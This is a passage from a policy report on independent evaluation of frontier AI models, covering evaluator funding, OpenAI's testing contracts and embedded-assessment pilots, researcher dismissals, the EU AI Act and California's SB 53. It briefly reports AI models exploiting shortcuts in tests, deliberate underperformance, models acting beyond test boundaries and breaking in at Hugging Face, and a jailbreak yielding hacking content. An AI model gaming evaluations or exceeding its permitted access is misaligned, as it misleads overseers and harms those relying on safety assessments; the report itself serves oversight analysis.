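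Outside testers sometimes get the same scores as the developer. The US government's testers matched Z.ai's results when they reran two of its public benchmarks for GLM-5.2. Usually, though, there is no second score to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score in 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Different test settings can cause such gaps, so the gaps don't measure bias, but developers' reports make the causes hard to trace. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries contained 17% of them on average.

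If a firm's interest in a good score raises its ordinary benchmark results, it should lower its results on tests for dangerous abilities. This inference is reasonable, but none of these sources measures the size of the effect.

### Dependence without a fee

Some AI reviewers are not paid by the firms they review. METR, for instance, takes no money from AI companies. But a firm that doesn't pay its reviewer may still choose it. OpenAI chose METR to review gpt-oss and could choose someone else next time. Duflo and colleagues doubted that central payment would work while the factory still chose its auditor.

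Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings because they need a developer's cooperation to test its future models. An evaluator that specialises in advanced AI has few other developers to turn to. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. In other kinds of auditing, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence, but Brundage and colleagues doubt AI auditors could stay below such a limit with so few leading developers.

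Open weights partly solve this problem because evaluators can test a released model without the developer's invitation, as several did with GLM-5.3. However, a developer whose assessment is contradicted may lose only some of its reputation, whereas Gujarat's auditors risked losing pay and future work if a re-check contradicted them.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Many writers on AI governance accept the comparison with other industries. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* compares developers that choose their evaluators with banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which could take a security to another rating agency if the first refused to give it the top grade. The paper proposes that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. That would reproduce two parts of the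 Gujarat reform. The paper also proposes that an oversight body inspect a sample of the evaluators' work.

One of its models is the fees that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. These fees pay for the FDA's review of trial results, but the companies usually still run or fund the trials, so the precedent is less reassuring than it seems. An AI version could likewise leave developers running the tests and make only the final judgement independent. The Cochrane findings suggest that much of the bias would already be in the evidence before that judgement was made.

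Assigning evaluators would also create problems. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects auditors appointed by a public body to have fewer conflicts of interest, but warns of delays and that private auditors may get less access than a public authority would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that if evaluators rotate, each new team must learn the developer's systems, and that few people have the necessary expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would probably suit AI too, because evaluators replaced every year might never get good at eliciting a model's abilities.

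None of these authors rejects the comparison outright, though Brundage and colleagues are the most cautious. They see a serious risk that auditors who compete for developers' contracts will approve whatever they are shown, and suggest that insurers or regulators could pay instead. But they consider the evidence on alternatives too limited to recommend one. In January 2026, they called for progress on the question by the end of the year.

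## Who sets the terms for outside evaluators

Besides payment, the terms of an outside evaluation determine who evaluates the model, what the evaluator may test, see and publish, and whether a bad result stops the release. American developers still set most of these terms themselves, by contract. The European Union has put some of them into law, but its strictest rules probably do not cover gpt-oss.

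### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one agreement, a tester may use its own work for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing any of it. The tester's work, everything an unreleased model produces, and the agreement itself are all confidential.

Under the looser terms in another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and does not cover non-commercial research on a version that OpenAI has made public. A tester on those terms could have reported freely on gpt-oss once it was released, but not on the copies that OpenAI had trained for harm, which produced the most important results, because OpenAI never released those copies.

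### OpenAI's 2026 papers on outside assessment

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is mainly about accuracy, and its examples include both overestimates and underestimates of what models can do. METR's first figures suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours. The UK AI Security Institute had the opposite problem on its simulated networks, where performance was still rising at the largest budget it tested, 100 million tokens.

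OpenAI wants evaluators to report which system they tested, with what tools and budget, and what claim the result supports. It also wants them to explain how they checked for refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance. In its playbook, OpenAI calls it "a measurement failure" when evaluators could have drawn out more of a model's ability but did not. Readers need developers to meet the same reporting standard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss study falls short of it. In that study, Wallace and colleagues tested hacking with simple tools and did not report how much computing their malicious training used.

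A second paper followed on 22 September, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts. According to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026), the paper sets out four areas for outside work and seven principles for how to do it.

The first area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It has to include its assumptions and any remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training had rewarded deception. Ahmad also wants them to attack OpenAI's safeguards with "grey box" access, which lets them see more than a customer can but not everything. Other authorised tests would examine how AI agents deal with access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions.

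Safety cases would cover external deployment, which presumably includes publishing weights. OpenAI is still some way from writing them to a high standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six days later, calls them an "aspirational north star".

The principles would give developers time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it, and let them request redactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI also listed independence, scientific rigour, security and clear responsibilities as priorities when it announced the programme.

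### Why a developer might want such terms

The security case for delaying publication is strong when the finding is a working attack. Testers at the UK institute found a single technique that got GPT-5.5 to produce harmful hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. A short delay lets the company block such a technique before everyone has access to it. For the same reason, software researchers have long given companies time to repair flaws before publishing them.

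In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside testing partners. Some cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. These risks are a good reason for strict rules on where and how outside evaluators run a dangerous model, but they have little bearing on who should approve the evaluators' conclusions.

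A developer could also protect accuracy without an approval right, by reading a draft, pointing out mistakes and publishing a reply if the evaluator disagreed. But under OpenAI's contracts, a tester who thinks OpenAI's correction is wrong still needs the company's permission to publish. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

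With open weights, OpenAI can fix a flaw only before it publishes the file. If the release falls within the period set aside for fixing evaluators' findings, people download a flawed model while the evaluator who knows about the flaw has to stay silent. That period should therefore end before the release, even if the release date has to move.

### The October dismissals

Outside evaluators learn a lot from a company's staff, and the company controls what its staff may tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not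 about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was the job. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) supports part of this by describing Korbak as OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated its models' break-in at Hugging Face. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

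Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. An employee assigned to help an evaluator can still send it something the company had good reason to protect. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, uses the dismissals as evidence against self-policing. The facts are too uncertain to show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising safety concerns. But Koch's argument has some force even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the company being evaluated wrote the rules on what its staff could share, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

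### From "employee-like access" to a pilot

On 9 September US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about reports that OpenAI restricted independent auditing of the Hugging Face incident. Three days later Altman promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found.

In that investigation, OpenAI restricted METR to one week of the models' activity and a set list of questions. It planned for METR to spend two days on its premises, but invited METR back twice when the first data proved inadequate. METR could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. Even so, METR saw far more than it had in the 2025 review of gpt-oss, when it worked from documents and a one-hour session.

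OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's access has widened again. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to saved versions of the model and to monitoring records. METR will set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI chose which run it would examine.

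Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted findings.

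The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be serious if OpenAI applied it to open-weight models, because every such model is internal until its developer releases it, and an evaluator could not warn the public before then. The board committee would still know, but it belongs to the foundation behind the company.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm information and explain how it limits the conclusions. This improves on the 2025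 contracts because readers will at least learn where the gaps are.

Critics told NPR that the pilot falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's Slack messages. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access was not what Altman had promised. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

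Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to embed evaluators, Constantin reports, and Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from a pool or from government, as in the Gujarat reform, but that neither source exists yet.

None of these pilots assesses a decision to publish weights. The best independent work on that question has come from evaluators who needed no agreement with the developer. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists its evaluations of the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement", whereas METR tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models in partnership with the companies. Without an agreement, however, evaluators have to wait for the release. METR published its evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 about six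 weeks after anyone could download the model.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models most strictly when they pose "systemic risk", which broadly means they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of these models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

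The Act does not require outside testing. Its recitals, which explain the law without creating duties, mention "internal or independent external testing", so a developer can comply by using its own staff. Constantin contrasts Anthropic's deal with Europe's system of conformity assessment, in which bodies with no commercial stake examine a product. That comparison is too favorable to the EU, because those bodies examine certain high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models, and manufacturers usually choose and pay them.

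The EU's code of practice goes further than the Act. Independent experts drafted it, the European Commission published it in July 2025, and developers can sign it as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as another model that has already been through the full process.
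- The developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception resembles Google's argument that a test of Gemini can cover Gemma, and it has the same weakness when people can alter the model.

Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and may do this by publishing the weights. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. These terms protect evaluators better than OpenAI's contracts do, but they apply to models already on the market, and an open model can spread widely during the delay.

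OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go far beyond the Act on outside evaluation, which the Act leaves optional. Meta is still bound by Article 55 and has to show that it complies in some other way, which it can try to do without an independent evaluator.

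The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, such as Llama 4. gpt-oss was released three days too late to qualify for that extension.

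The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from writing most of the technical documentation it requires for other general-purpose models, provided the licence is free and open. Licences that restrict large users may not qualify, which could exclude Meta's Llama licence and perhaps the new one for GLM-5.3. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so an open-weight model in that category has the same testing duties as a closed one. Other open-weight models have no testing duties.

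### Does gpt-oss count as a systemic-risk model?

The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. OpenAI reports in its model card that the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which allows a rough estimate:

2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

The third number is the chip's top speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The 0.4 is the fraction of that speed the chips are assumed to have averaged, which is normal for a large run but a guess for this one. The result is less than a third of the threshold.

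The conclusion does not depend much on the guess. Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, which no real run achieves, the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic, the top speed would double, and the chips would have had to average about 67% of it to reach the threshold. The true figure may well be lower than 3 × 10²⁴, because gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, reaching 3 × 10²⁴ would have required processing nearly 100 trillion tokens.

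The larger uncertainty is what the 2.1 million hours include. The Commission's guidelines also count computing used for further training and for generating synthetic training data. If OpenAI left this computing out of its figure, the total would be higher, but the missing part would have to be more than twice as large as the estimated run.

Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, well above the threshold, but gpt-oss is much stronger at science and mathematics. Developers now get more ability from each operation, so a fixed threshold covers older, less efficient models while missing some newer, more capable ones.

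The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can consider test results, the number of parameters and how many people and businesses use the model, so the millions of monthly downloads of gpt-oss would be relevant. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

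Most people who modify a model don't take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, those duties generally apply to them only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

### California's disclosure rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the estimate above, training gpt-oss took about 3% of that number of operations.

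These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model above the threshold, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law covers both open and closed releases. It does not require developers to use outside evaluators, so they can comply by reporting that none took part.

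Disclosure still has some value. If SB 53 had covered Llama 4, Meta would have had to summarise the results of its weapons tests, which it left out of the model card. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company of Meta's size, but a public finding that it had misled people might hurt it more.

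The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern only to METR could not safely rely on this protection.

### Which powers each arrangement removes

| Arrangement | Choice of evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication | Release |
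|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm must approve | Firm |
| OpenAI's 2026 pilots | Firm | Agreed with the firm | Firm, but evaluators can report refusals | Evaluator, subject to redactions and a ban on internal-only results | Firm |
| EU code of practice | Firm, from qualified independent bodies | Must cover systemic risks | Must be adequate | Firm can usually delay post-release findings by 30 business days at most | Firm |
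| Evaluation by the European Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission can demand it | Commission | Commission can order withdrawal |
| SB 53 | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm must disclose outsiders' role | Firm |
| Tests of downloaded weights | Evaluator | Evaluator | Full access to the released file | Evaluator | Already happened |

The voluntary arrangements have mostly reduced the firm's control over access and publication, but the firm still chooses the evaluator. The framework that Z.ai helped write would give auditors full access to the weights, though it is also voluntary.

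Only the Commission can take over all the powers in the first four columns over a developer's objection, and only for models the Act covers. Its power over release is much weaker for open weights than for closed models. Neither the Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to wait for official approval before publishing a model, and a later order to withdraw the model doesn't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.
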